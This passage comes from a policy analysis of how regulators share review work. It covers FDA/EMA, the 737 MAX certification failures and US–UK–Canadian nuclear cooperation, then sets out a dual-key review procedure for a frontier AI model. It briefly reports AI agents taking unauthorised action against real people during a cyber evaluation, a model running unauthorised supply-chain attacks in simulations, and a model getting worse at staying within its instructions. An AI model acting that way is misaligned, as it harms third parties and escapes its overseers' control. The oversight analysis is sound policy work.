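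**Published reasons.** Much of what outsiders know about disagreement between the FDA and EMA comes from the reports the agencies publish separately. Even these reports have gaps. Kühler and colleagues had to leave six of their 52 drugs out of one comparison because the FDA had blacked out part of the use the company requested. EMA's committee votes if it cannot reach a consensus, and members who disagree can attach their reasons to its opinion. AI regulators could also publish separate reports and dissents, with dangerous details removed. Staff can remove those details after the decision, so only writing the reasons would delay the developer. Some officials may keep quiet if they expect a minister or a company to attack them by name, so a regulator could publish dissents without names.

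These safeguards would probably make open disagreement more common. Lecanemab's maker could sell the drug in the United States during the four months that EMA's committee took to reconsider, but under a dual-key rule an AI developer in the same position would have to wait. The law should therefore provide for re-examination by different staff within a short, fixed deadline, and let the reviewers consider a narrower release. Reviewers who disagreed about offering a model to the public might still agree to its release to approved laboratories.

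## Lessons from aircraft and nuclear reactors

A single fault in an airliner or a reactor can kill hundreds of people at once, whereas regulators can usually withdraw a bad drug after the first patients are harmed. Even so, aviation and nuclear regulators rely on foreign colleagues' work, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, showed the danger of doing so.

### How Europe validates an American aircraft

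Before airlines can fly a new aircraft, a regulator must certify that its design meets the safety rules. For Boeing's aircraft that regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the American certificate for Europe, without repeating the whole investigation. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three routes:

- **Acceptance.** The American approval is valid in Europe as it stands, with no technical work by EASA.
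- **Streamlined validation.** EASA issues its own approval, also without technical work.
- **Validation under a work plan.** EASA examines some parts of the design, chosen by risk, and relies on the FAA's findings for the rest.

The first two come close to recognition, and the third is reliance. A new airliner would normally take the third route.

EASA uses a list of "safety emphasis items" to decide what to examine on large aeroplanes. The version EASA (2025) issued in December added multicore processors, guidance on a system safety requirement, and the classification of runway accidents in which an aircraft leaves the tarmac. It also dropped two items on off-the-shelf electronics. EASA says it will keep revising the list in light of certification projects, new technology and experience in service. The FAA has a matching list for European aircraft, which includes points where the two sets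 of rules differ significantly.

Such a list directs scarce specialists to known hazards. It helps less when the manufacturer describes a new function in its documents as a minor change to an old one.

### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737. The FAA approved the first model in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Investigators suspected that MCAS had reacted to false readings from one faulty sensor, according to DW.

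The FAA then asked an international panel to review how it had certified the flight-control system. The panel had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including the EU's, and an independent chairman. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel's findings are in Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and several of them bear directly on reliance:

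- **No complete description.** The documents that Boeing sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. The material was extensive but fragmented, so reviewers struggled to judge whether the system met the rules.
- **Outdated documents.** Boeing first designed the software for a high-speed manoeuvre and later modified it for low-speed flight, where it acted much more aggressively. Some of the certification documents did not keep up, including parts of the safety analysis.
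- **Too little independent knowledge.** The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff acting on its behalf. It knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.
- **Missing information for pilots.** Somebody decided to remove MCAS from the draft operating manual. The FAA board that assesses training needs was therefore not fully aware of it.
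- **An untested assumption.** Boeing assumed that pilots would respond immediately to heavy control forces, as FAA guidance allowed. The crews in the two accidents did not act as the assumption predicted.

The panel did not conclude that delegation is unsafe in itself. Most aviation authorities delegate, and airliners had a very good safety record, with about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The panel also found that the FAA had correctly followed its rule for changed aircraft, but that rule treated changes separately and did not require an analysis of how they all interacted.

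A foreign regulator that relied on the FAA would have inherited these gaps. The panel reviewed the American certification, not EASA's validation, so its findings do not show what EASA asked about MCAS in 2017. But EASA could not easily have learned the software's full behaviour from FAA colleagues who did not understand it. The panel also asked the FAA to work with other authorities to revise the rule for changed aircraft, because the authorities had harmonised their approach. A second regulator that applied much the same rule might have made the same mistake even if it had repeated the whole review.

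EASA's involvement had also been shrinking. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that the agreement, which dates from May 2011, had led to progressively less European work on projects that the FAA approved. AviTrader (2017) reported a revision of the procedures that allowed more approvals without technical work by the second authority. The revision took effect in March 2018, after the FAA had approved both the first MAX and its successor, so it cannot have caused the failure. But it shows that the two authorities were moving toward relying more on each other's approvals just before the crashes.

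### What Europe changed afterwards

EASA did its own review of the redesigned MAX. According to EASA, about 20 of its experts worked on it for about 20 months, which is about 33 years of expert work if they all worked full time. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, 68 days after the FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020. EASA also persuaded Boeing to commit to further safety improvements after the aircraft returned to service.

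The separate review delayed the MAX's return to Europe by only about ten weeks, because much of the work had run alongside the FAA's. It also secured changes that were not strictly required for the aircraft's return to service. However, the review's 33 years of work would be a lot to repeat for every aircraft, and EASA kept the agreement.

EASA now examines more of each American design. Patrick Ky, then its director, said the agency would make its own assessments and become more involved, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*. He also said that Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X, had raised questions about how EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration worked together. Sassofia (2026), a training company, reports that EASA now looks much more closely at flight controls, avionics and human factors in new Boeing programmes. This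 is only one company's account, and EASA does not appear to have published figures on how much more work it does.

### US–Canadian cooperation on one reactor

Nuclear regulators have tried to share work on new designs from the beginning. Several companies each want to build the same design of small modular reactor (a reactor made largely in factories) in several countries. In August 2019, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) agreed in a memorandum to cooperate (CNSC, 2019).

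A developer typically sends the Canadian and US nuclear regulators a paper on one technical question. Their specialists study it together and publish a joint report, which each regulator can use in its own review. Each still makes its own licence decision. The first joint report, on the construction code for the pressure vessel of X-energy's Xe-100, came out in August 2021. It was 23 pages long and took about 13 months from the company's submission, according to Nuclear News' *CNSC, NRC complete joint report on the Xe-100 SMR* (2021). That is slow for a report of that length, but the regulators were also working out how to cooperate.

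Later reports covered fuel made of coated particles, known as TRISO, and the faults that could start an accident in a reactor cooled by molten salt. Two more concerned the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt water-cooled reactor designed by GE Hitachi, now GE Vernova Hitachi:

1. **The building.** The company wanted to make the containment and reactor building from steel plates filled with concrete, a technique that is unfamiliar in reactor buildings.
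2. **The safety strategy.** The company set out its general approach to preventing accidents and limiting their effects.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that CNSC found both proposals generally consistent with Canadian rules but identified areas that needed more work. CNSC used the reports in its review of an application to build the reactor at Darlington, Ontario, and granted the construction licence in April 2025. The NRC continued its own assessment for an American project.

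British regulators joined the work on the same design. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reports in *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) that it used the US–Canadian work on the building and CNSC's detailed review of how reliably the reactor could shut down. The company also presented its control systems to all three regulators at once.

None of the three regulators has published a measured saving, but ONR's figures allow a rough comparison of the second step of its design assessment, in which it judges whether a design is fundamentally acceptable.

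| Design | Foreign assessments available | Length of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BWRX-300 | Substantial US and Canadian work | About 12 months |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | None reported | 16 months |
| Holtec SMR-300 | Little beyond the fuel | About 20 months, as planned |

The design with the most foreign work behind it took the least time to assess, as expected if cooperation speeds up reviews. But three designs are too few to establish the cause, and the cases differed in other ways. Holtec had nearly doubled its reactor's power before the assessment began, and Rolls-Royce was preparing for a third, more detailed step. Regulators can also speed up without foreign help. In July 2025 the NRC cut its planned review of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming from 26 months to 19.

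No BWRX-300 reactor has operated yet, so nobody can say whether the joint reviews caught the serious flaws. The aviation record is much more troubling, but it includes evidence of what reviewers missed.

### The US–UK agreement of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 ONR and the NRC signed a new agreement that goes further. They aim to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one. Each regulator is to lead on some parts of a review and, after checks, recognise the other's work on the rest. When one has already assessed a design, the other is to accept as much of that assessment as it can. *World Nuclear News* expected this to cut the time needed to get a licence from three or four years to about two (*Raft of US-UK nuclear deals ahead of Trump visit*).

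British regulators have since written the rules for doing this. In May 2026, ONR, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales published a joint policy, *Leveraging international regulators’ assessments*. Previously the developer had to show that foreign material met British expectations. Now the British regulators will ask their foreign counterparts directly how those regulators reached their judgements. Before relying on a foreign assessment, they will consider how much of it they can see, how similar the foreign standards are, and how important and novel the issue is. They will then decide whether to make a light check, sample selected parts, or do a full assessment.

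The policy includes two examples, both from before its publication.

| | Holtec fuel and control rods | BWRX-300 building |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier assessment | The NRC had reviewed them, and reactors worldwide already used them | A joint US–Canadian review |
| Importance to safety | High | High |
| Novelty | Low | Moderate |
| What ONR did | Checked that the new reactor would use them within proven limits | Took samples, studied topics the others had not covered, and held workshops with both regulators |

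In its light check of the fuel, ONR confirmed both that the NRC had approved the fuel and that the new reactor would keep it within the conditions in which it had already proved safe. A similar check would have been very useful for MCAS, because Boeing extended software meant for high speeds to low speeds without fully updating the safety documents.

By late 2026 the agreement had produced policies, meetings and new projects, but apparently no completed design assessment. Work on the BWRX-300 shrank early in the year because Britain had not chosen it for its first small reactor project. ONR, the NRC and CNSC kept working on one question, how different a reactor's backup control systems must be from its main ones.

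The British government asked ONR to begin assessing the Xe-100 in September 2026. X-energy hopes that British reviewers will use documents that the NRC has already examined. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) says the assessment should take about three years, but does not make clear whether this includes work on the site. If it covers the design alone, that is a year longer than the agreement's target. The government later endorsed X-energy's planned plant at Hartlepool in principle, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*, but the endorsement was not a judgement about safety.

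Holtec's SMR-300 could test the agreement in the other direction, by showing whether the larger regulator is willing to rely on the smaller one. Holtec (2026) announced in June that the design had completed the British assessment while the NRC was still reviewing the company's American construction permit. The NRC had already sat in on one of ONR's technical meetings with the company, and under the agreement it should now accept as much of the British work as it can.

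### Choosing what to examine together

In both fields, the second reviewer's understanding of the new feature mattered most. ONR could ask useful questions about the BWRX-300's building because it had assessed similar technology before and could question the people who had done the earlier reviews. The FAA's reviewers knew too little about MCAS to challenge Boeing, so their approval gave other authorities less assurance than it seemed to.

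Access to original data also mattered. The 2019 panel spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification records because the company had the fullest account of how MCAS had changed. The British policy treats heavily redacted reports and short summaries as weak evidence that will hardly reduce a reviewer's own work. A second regulator needs the right to question both the manufacturer and the first regulator, since the first regulator may not know what it has missed.

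Reviewers also have to choose which topics deserve their limited time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design has 20 parts. Two are new, and each has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. The first reviewer misses 30% of the flaws in those parts because its staff have seen nothing similar. The other 18 parts are familiar. Each has a 1% chance of a flaw, and the first reviewer misses 10% of these. The expected number of flaws left after the first review is:

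2 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 18 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.078

A second reviewer has time to study two parts closely and will find 70% of the flaws remaining in them. Studying the two new parts cuts the expected number of remaining flaws by more than half, to 0.036, while studying two familiar parts cuts it by only about 2%, to 0.0766.

The US–Canadian topics mostly fit this advice. An American Nuclear Society article, *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*, describes a Westinghouse microreactor that would leave the factory with its fuel already loaded, unlike any reactor that either regulator had licensed. The regulators could learn about such a feature together and both would still have examined it, whereas if they divided the file, only one of them would.

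Convenience has also influenced what regulators review together. Developers write the papers under review, so they have a large say in the topics, and a company has little reason to draw attention to the weakest part of its design. The US–UK agreement favours designs that are already in licensing or ready for it, and cooperation on the BWRX-300 faded when Britain had no project for it. Convenience is a sensible basis for choosing which designs to work on, but it would be a poor basis for choosing which parts of a design to examine.

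Recognising what is new is harder. Formally, the MAX was a changed version of an aircraft that had flown for decades. A reviewer who looked only for items labelled as novel could easily have missed MCAS, so reviewers should also look for familiar parts that now do something different or work under different conditions.

For an AI safety case, the equivalent of MCAS could be an agent that the developer tests with read-only access to a user's email and later allows to send messages and make payments. The weights might be identical, but the old test results in the file would provide little evidence about the new risk. The developer should have to rewrite the whole affected argument, not just add a note to the list of changes. The national regulator and the international body should then each read the file and list the claims that depend on a new ability, a new use or evidence from an earlier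 model. They could study those claims together, with access to the full logs and the developer's testers, before writing separate conclusions. The developer could suggest topics but should not decide the final list. One reviewer could still rely on the other's inspection of things that have not changed, such as data-centre security. A reviewer that lacks the logs, or has nobody who understands the new ability, should give the other's approval little weight and run its own tests.

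## A joint review of one AI system, step by step

Regulators can combine practices from medicines, aviation and nuclear regulation into one procedure for frontier AI. The version below is this reference's own illustration, and no government has adopted it. The example is M2, an imagined successor to model M. The developer wants to offer M2 to the public online while keeping the weights on its own servers, and the release needs dual-key approval. The timings and staff numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

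### The procedure

| When | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Joint advice | The developer sends both reviewers one package of plans. They discuss it, agree who will build which new tests, and each give their own advice |
| Day 0 | One submission | Both reviewers confirm that they have the complete file, with a common core and a short annex for each |
| Days 1–2 | Division of tests | The reviewers share out the routine checks and choose the tests that both will run |
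| Days 3–30 | Separate preliminary views | Each reviewer works alone and writes down its opinion of the main claims |
| Days 31–35 | Exchange | They swap these opinions and meet to discuss them |
| Days 36–38 | One list of questions | They merge their questions and send the list to the developer, which has until day 52 to answer |
| Days 39–66 | Two assessment reports | Each finishes its tests, reads the answers and writes its own report |
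| Day 70 | Two decisions | Both announce their decisions at the same hour |
| After release | Updates | The developer reports every change to both reviewers, who give it a short or a full review |

Sixty of the 70 days are ordinary review. The reviewers spend the other ten dividing the tests, exchanging opinions and merging their questions, which a lone reviewer would not need to do.

The routine checks include confirming the model's fingerprint, inspecting the data centre and rerunning standard tests with agreed settings. Both reviewers examine the developer's main argument that M2 cannot cause serious harm. They should use hacking tests more sparingly, because these can cause harm themselves. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Running the same dangerous test twice roughly doubles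 the chance of an accident, so a second team should repeat it only if the main argument depends on the result.

The two reviewers write separate reports on M2, because a joint report might leave out whatever they could not agree on, which is what a government or a court would most want to read. AISI and its American counterpart did publish a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. One report was enough in that case because neither institute had to approve anything.

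The reviewers announce their decisions together so that an early national approval cannot put pressure on the international body.

### How long it takes

Suppose the national review takes N days and the international review takes I days. If the developer applies to one reviewer after the other, g days pass between the first decision and the second application. In concurrent review, the reviewers spend c days on coordination. Under reliance, the second reviewer already has the file, waits for the first decision, and then spends r days checking the first reviewer's report. The first review takes F days, whichever body does it.

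The table uses g = 30, c = 10 and r = 15.

| Arrangement | Total wait | Both reviews take 60 days | One takes 60 and the other 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | N + g + I | 150 days | 180 days |
| Concurrent | max(N, I) + c | 70 days | 100 days |
| Reliance | F + r | 75 days | 75 or 105 days |

Most of the time saved comes from overlapping the two reviews. A developer that applied to the second reviewer on the day of the first decision would still wait 120 days. Concurrent review is only five days faster than reliance here, and it would be slower if coordination took more than 15 days. Speed is therefore a weak reason for choosing between them.

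If the national regulator needs 60 days and the international body needs 90, a concurrent review takes 90 days. Cutting the national review to 30 days would save the developer no time, while cutting the international review to 75 days would save 15. A government that wants quicker decisions might do better to pay for staff at the international body than at its own regulator.

When one regulator relies on the other's report, a slow reviewer can go unnoticed. The developer waits 75 days if the faster body goes first and the slower one only checks its report, but 105 days if the slower body goes first. The developer will therefore prefer the faster body to go first, but then the slower one never does the full review that the second key is for.

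### How much work it takes

Suppose again that a full review takes 400 staff days and that each reviewer misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. A reviewer that only checks the other's report catches 30% of the flaws the other missed.

| Arrangement | Staff days, first reviewer | Staff days, second reviewer | Total | Serious flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1% |
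| Concurrent, nothing divided | 420 | 420 | 840 | 1% |
| The M2 procedure | 360 | 360 | 720 | 2.2% |
| Work-sharing, everything divided | 250 | 250 | 500 | 7% |
| Reliance | 400 | 40 | 440 | 7% |

Concurrent review takes slightly more staff time than two separate reviews, because each reviewer spends 20 days on meetings and shared documents. But the developer saves work, since it writes one file and answers one list of questions. Work-sharing and reliance cut the reviewers' effort by 38% and 45% respectively, but let through seven times as many flaws.

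The figures for M2 assume that 160 of the 400 days go on routine work. Each reviewer spends 80 days doing half of the routine work, 20 days checking the other half, 240 days doing all of the remaining work, and 20 days on coordination. Together, the two reviewers miss 7% of serious flaws in the routine part and 1% of those in the rest, or 2.2% overall if a fifth of serious flaws lie in the routine part.

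Dividing the routine work saves 120 staff days, or 14%, compared with undivided concurrent review, but the reviewers miss more than twice as many flaws, which is a poor trade-off. If only one serious flaw in twenty lies in the routine part, they miss 1.3%, and dividing the work is easier to defend. Nobody will know the true share at first, so for the first few models both reviewers could do all the routine work and record whether the second team found anything in each check. They could then divide only the checks where it found nothing.

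They could save more by dividing the work of building tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model must break into, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Running the test costs very little by comparison. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that OpenAI's model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 12 attempts cost about $2,000.

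Two reviewers could therefore each build half of the new tests and still both run the most important ones. Each would then have its own results instead of relying on the other's report. They would share any blind spot in a test's design, so each should also keep one test that the other has not seen.

### Short testing windows and fast releases

Outside testers now get far less than 70 days. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes assessments that last more than 20 business days, about four weeks. Testers with more time can design their own methods, fix faulty tests and run them again, but developers have to assign staff to help them and may have to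 delay a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that independent testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, and that the developer decides whether they get access.

Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026) and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In between, it published safety documents for two other releases: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) on 7 October and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

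A 70-day review would delay each of these models by 70 days, but it need not reduce the number of releases in a year if the reviewers can handle several files at once. The developer can train the next model while the reviewers examine the last one. Three new files in 75 days is an average of one every 25 days, so about 70 ÷ 25 = 2.8 files would be under review at any time.

Staffing then depends on how many files need a full review. Three full reviews at 360 staff days each would take 1,080 staff days, or about 20 people at each reviewing body over the roughly 54 working days in that period, for this one developer. If only GPT-6.2 Astra had a full review and the other two had short reviews of 40 staff days each, about eight people would be enough. Belfield's assumption that a company does only one or two frontier training runs a year may still be right, but the reviewers' workload would depend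 on releases as well as training runs.

A short review could start from an addendum to the existing file, much as OpenAI wrote the Terra document as an addendum to Astra's. Both reviewers would run a fixed set of tests over about ten days, and either could insist on a full review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that for a minor update, testers may need only to query the model, with little information about how the developer made it. For M2, the fixed set should also include a check that the model stays within its instructions, because GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at this.

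A developer could take advantage of short reviews by splitting a large change into several small ones. Suppose both reviewers allow a model to raise novices' success rate at a dangerous biology task by up to eight percentage points, and each update to M2 adds three. No single update exceeds the limit, but three together add nine points. The reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full review, not with the update before it.

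### One reviewer approves and the other refuses

If the national regulator approves M2 and the international body refuses, the developer cannot release it. The two reports would show where the reviewers disagree, which may be about something that more work can resolve, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous help from the model. The procedure could allow 30 days for another test and a re-examination by different staff, which would bring the developer's wait to 100 days. Belfield also suggests that regulators who are not satisfied could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release.

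More testing would not help if the reviewers disagreed about what to compare M2 with. In the earlier biology trial, the new model raised novices' success rate by one percentage point over today's public models but by ten over the tools of 2021. If M2 gave the same results, the national regulator would approve it based on the first comparison and the international body would refuse it based on the second, although both accepted the same data.

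In that case, refusing M2 would achieve little by itself, because nine of the ten points come from models already on sale. The international body is in effect objecting to the whole series of releases, which no decision about a single model can address. The states behind the law would have to either choose the baseline, preferably before the first application, or give the international body power to reopen earlier approvals.

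When the national regulator and the international body disagree, the law should not let a third body decide. If a third body could overrule the international body's refusal, the developer would need to persuade only that body and the national regulator.

### New evidence appears after a decision

Evidence about a frontier model often appears after the model's release. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software that other people rely on. The Zero Energy result followed on 1 December. The publication dates do not show when OpenAI or British officials first saw the findings. Even so, a 70-day review could not have produced a test that took five months to build.

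Suppose first that one reviewer has approved M2, and a dangerous finding emerges while the other is still finishing its review. Neither approval takes effect until both reviewers have approved, so the one that approved M2 can reopen its decision before anyone is using the model.

After release, whoever makes the finding would send it to both reviewers on the same day. Each would have ten days to say whether its approval still stood, and either could suspend its approval at once if the danger were urgent. M2 would need both approvals to stay on sale. The developer could cut off access because it keeps the weights on its own servers. If it had published the weights, people could keep using their copies whatever the reviewers decided.

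Two reviewers could follow this procedure and still disagree about how much a late finding proves. The Straits Times reports that the Zero Energy network had no human defenders, and that AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards. One reviewer might conclude that the public version poses little danger, because those safeguards would block most attacks. The other might point to AISI's statement that its results were "a floor, not a ceiling". They could ask the developer to repeat the test with the safeguards on, although anyone who stole the weights could remove them.

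Reviewers may also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and businesses depend on. Suspending it would be easier if each approval listed the findings that would end it. For M2, these might include any sign that it could break into a network that the previous model could not. Engadget reported a real example of such a change, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt and GPT-6 Astra solved it on every run it finished.

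### One government withholds part of the file

Suppose the national government classifies M2's hacking results and refuses to show them to the international body. The common core would still have to list each missing item, who withheld it, and which claims depend on it. The international body would then know what it could not check and could run its own hacking tests on the model. It could also approve a narrower version of M2 that refuses all hacking work, because it can test those refusals without seeing the classified results.

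A government-funded research centre, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, might help by confirming to the international body that the classified results support the developer's claims. Mingyan Liu proposes these centres as assessors in the Federation of American Scientists paper. They have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, so the international body would have reason to doubt them if it suspected their government of hiding something.

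No procedure can make a government hand over a file. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Britain's AI minister credited conversations with the Americans for restoring AISI's access in the dispute of autumn 2026. A new treaty body might have less goodwill. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

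The least bad rule seems to be one that allows the international body to refuse an incomplete file but doesn't require it to. A government with leading AI companies might leave the treaty if the body had to refuse every incomplete file. If the body had to approve the model anyway, governments could withhold whatever they liked without consequence. Giving the body a choice would still leave it open to political pressure whenever a file was incomplete.

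### Does coordination add delay?

Coordination makes the joint review ten days longer than a single review, but it would have to take more than 90 days to cancel the time saved over two reviews in a row. To limit the delay, reviewers that have not agreed on a list of questions by day 38 should each send their own and carry on. In an emergency, they could also stop dividing the work, as the Access Consortium's regulators did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

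Developers would probably object more to the review itself. When the White House was drafting its executive order on frontier AI, some industry officials wanted the government's testing window cut to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The M2 procedure takes 70 days, five times as long. Better coordination could remove at most ten of those days, so a 14-day limit would require a much smaller review.

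### Would a strong national reviewer dominate?

A national regulator with stronger legal powers, classified information and a working relationship with the developer could have far more influence than an international body. To limit that influence, the international body would get the file directly from the developer, run its own tests, and write down its opinion before hearing the national regulator's.

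But the home country's testers may not be better equipped. The American testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At an assumed cost of $250,000 per person, that would pay for 40 people. Reviewing models from five developers that release as often as OpenAI would take about that many, even if most updates had only a short review. A well-funded international body could easily have more testers.

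The greater danger may be that the government influences the national reviewer's findings. The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Citing two unnamed former officials, it said that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The international body therefore has good reason to test the main claims itself.

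Outsiders could check whether one reviewer dominates the other by counting how often each changes its preliminary opinion to match the other's. If the international body gave way in nine disagreements out of ten, that would be a warning sign. But if the reviewers disagreed about only two or three models a year, it would take several years to collect ten disagreements.

### Would developers write for the weaker reviewer?

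Under a dual-key rule, a developer needs approval from both reviewers, so on each topic it has reason to write its safety case to satisfy whichever reviewer is stricter. If it needed only one approval, it could choose the more lenient reviewer and write its safety case for that reviewer.

Dividing the tests brings the problem back. If the developer knows that only the international body will check how M2 behaves in other languages, and that the body has only two people who can do this, the developer may put little effort into that part of the file. The reviewers should not tell the developer who is checking what, and they could divide the tests differently from one model to the next.

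A reviewer with less money can also make a model look safer than it is. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If the poorer reviewer ran the hacking tests on a small computing budget, M2 might score low, and the developer could cite that score as evidence of safety. During the joint advice, the two reviewers should agree on a minimum budget for each test, and the developer should pay both reviewers' computing costs.
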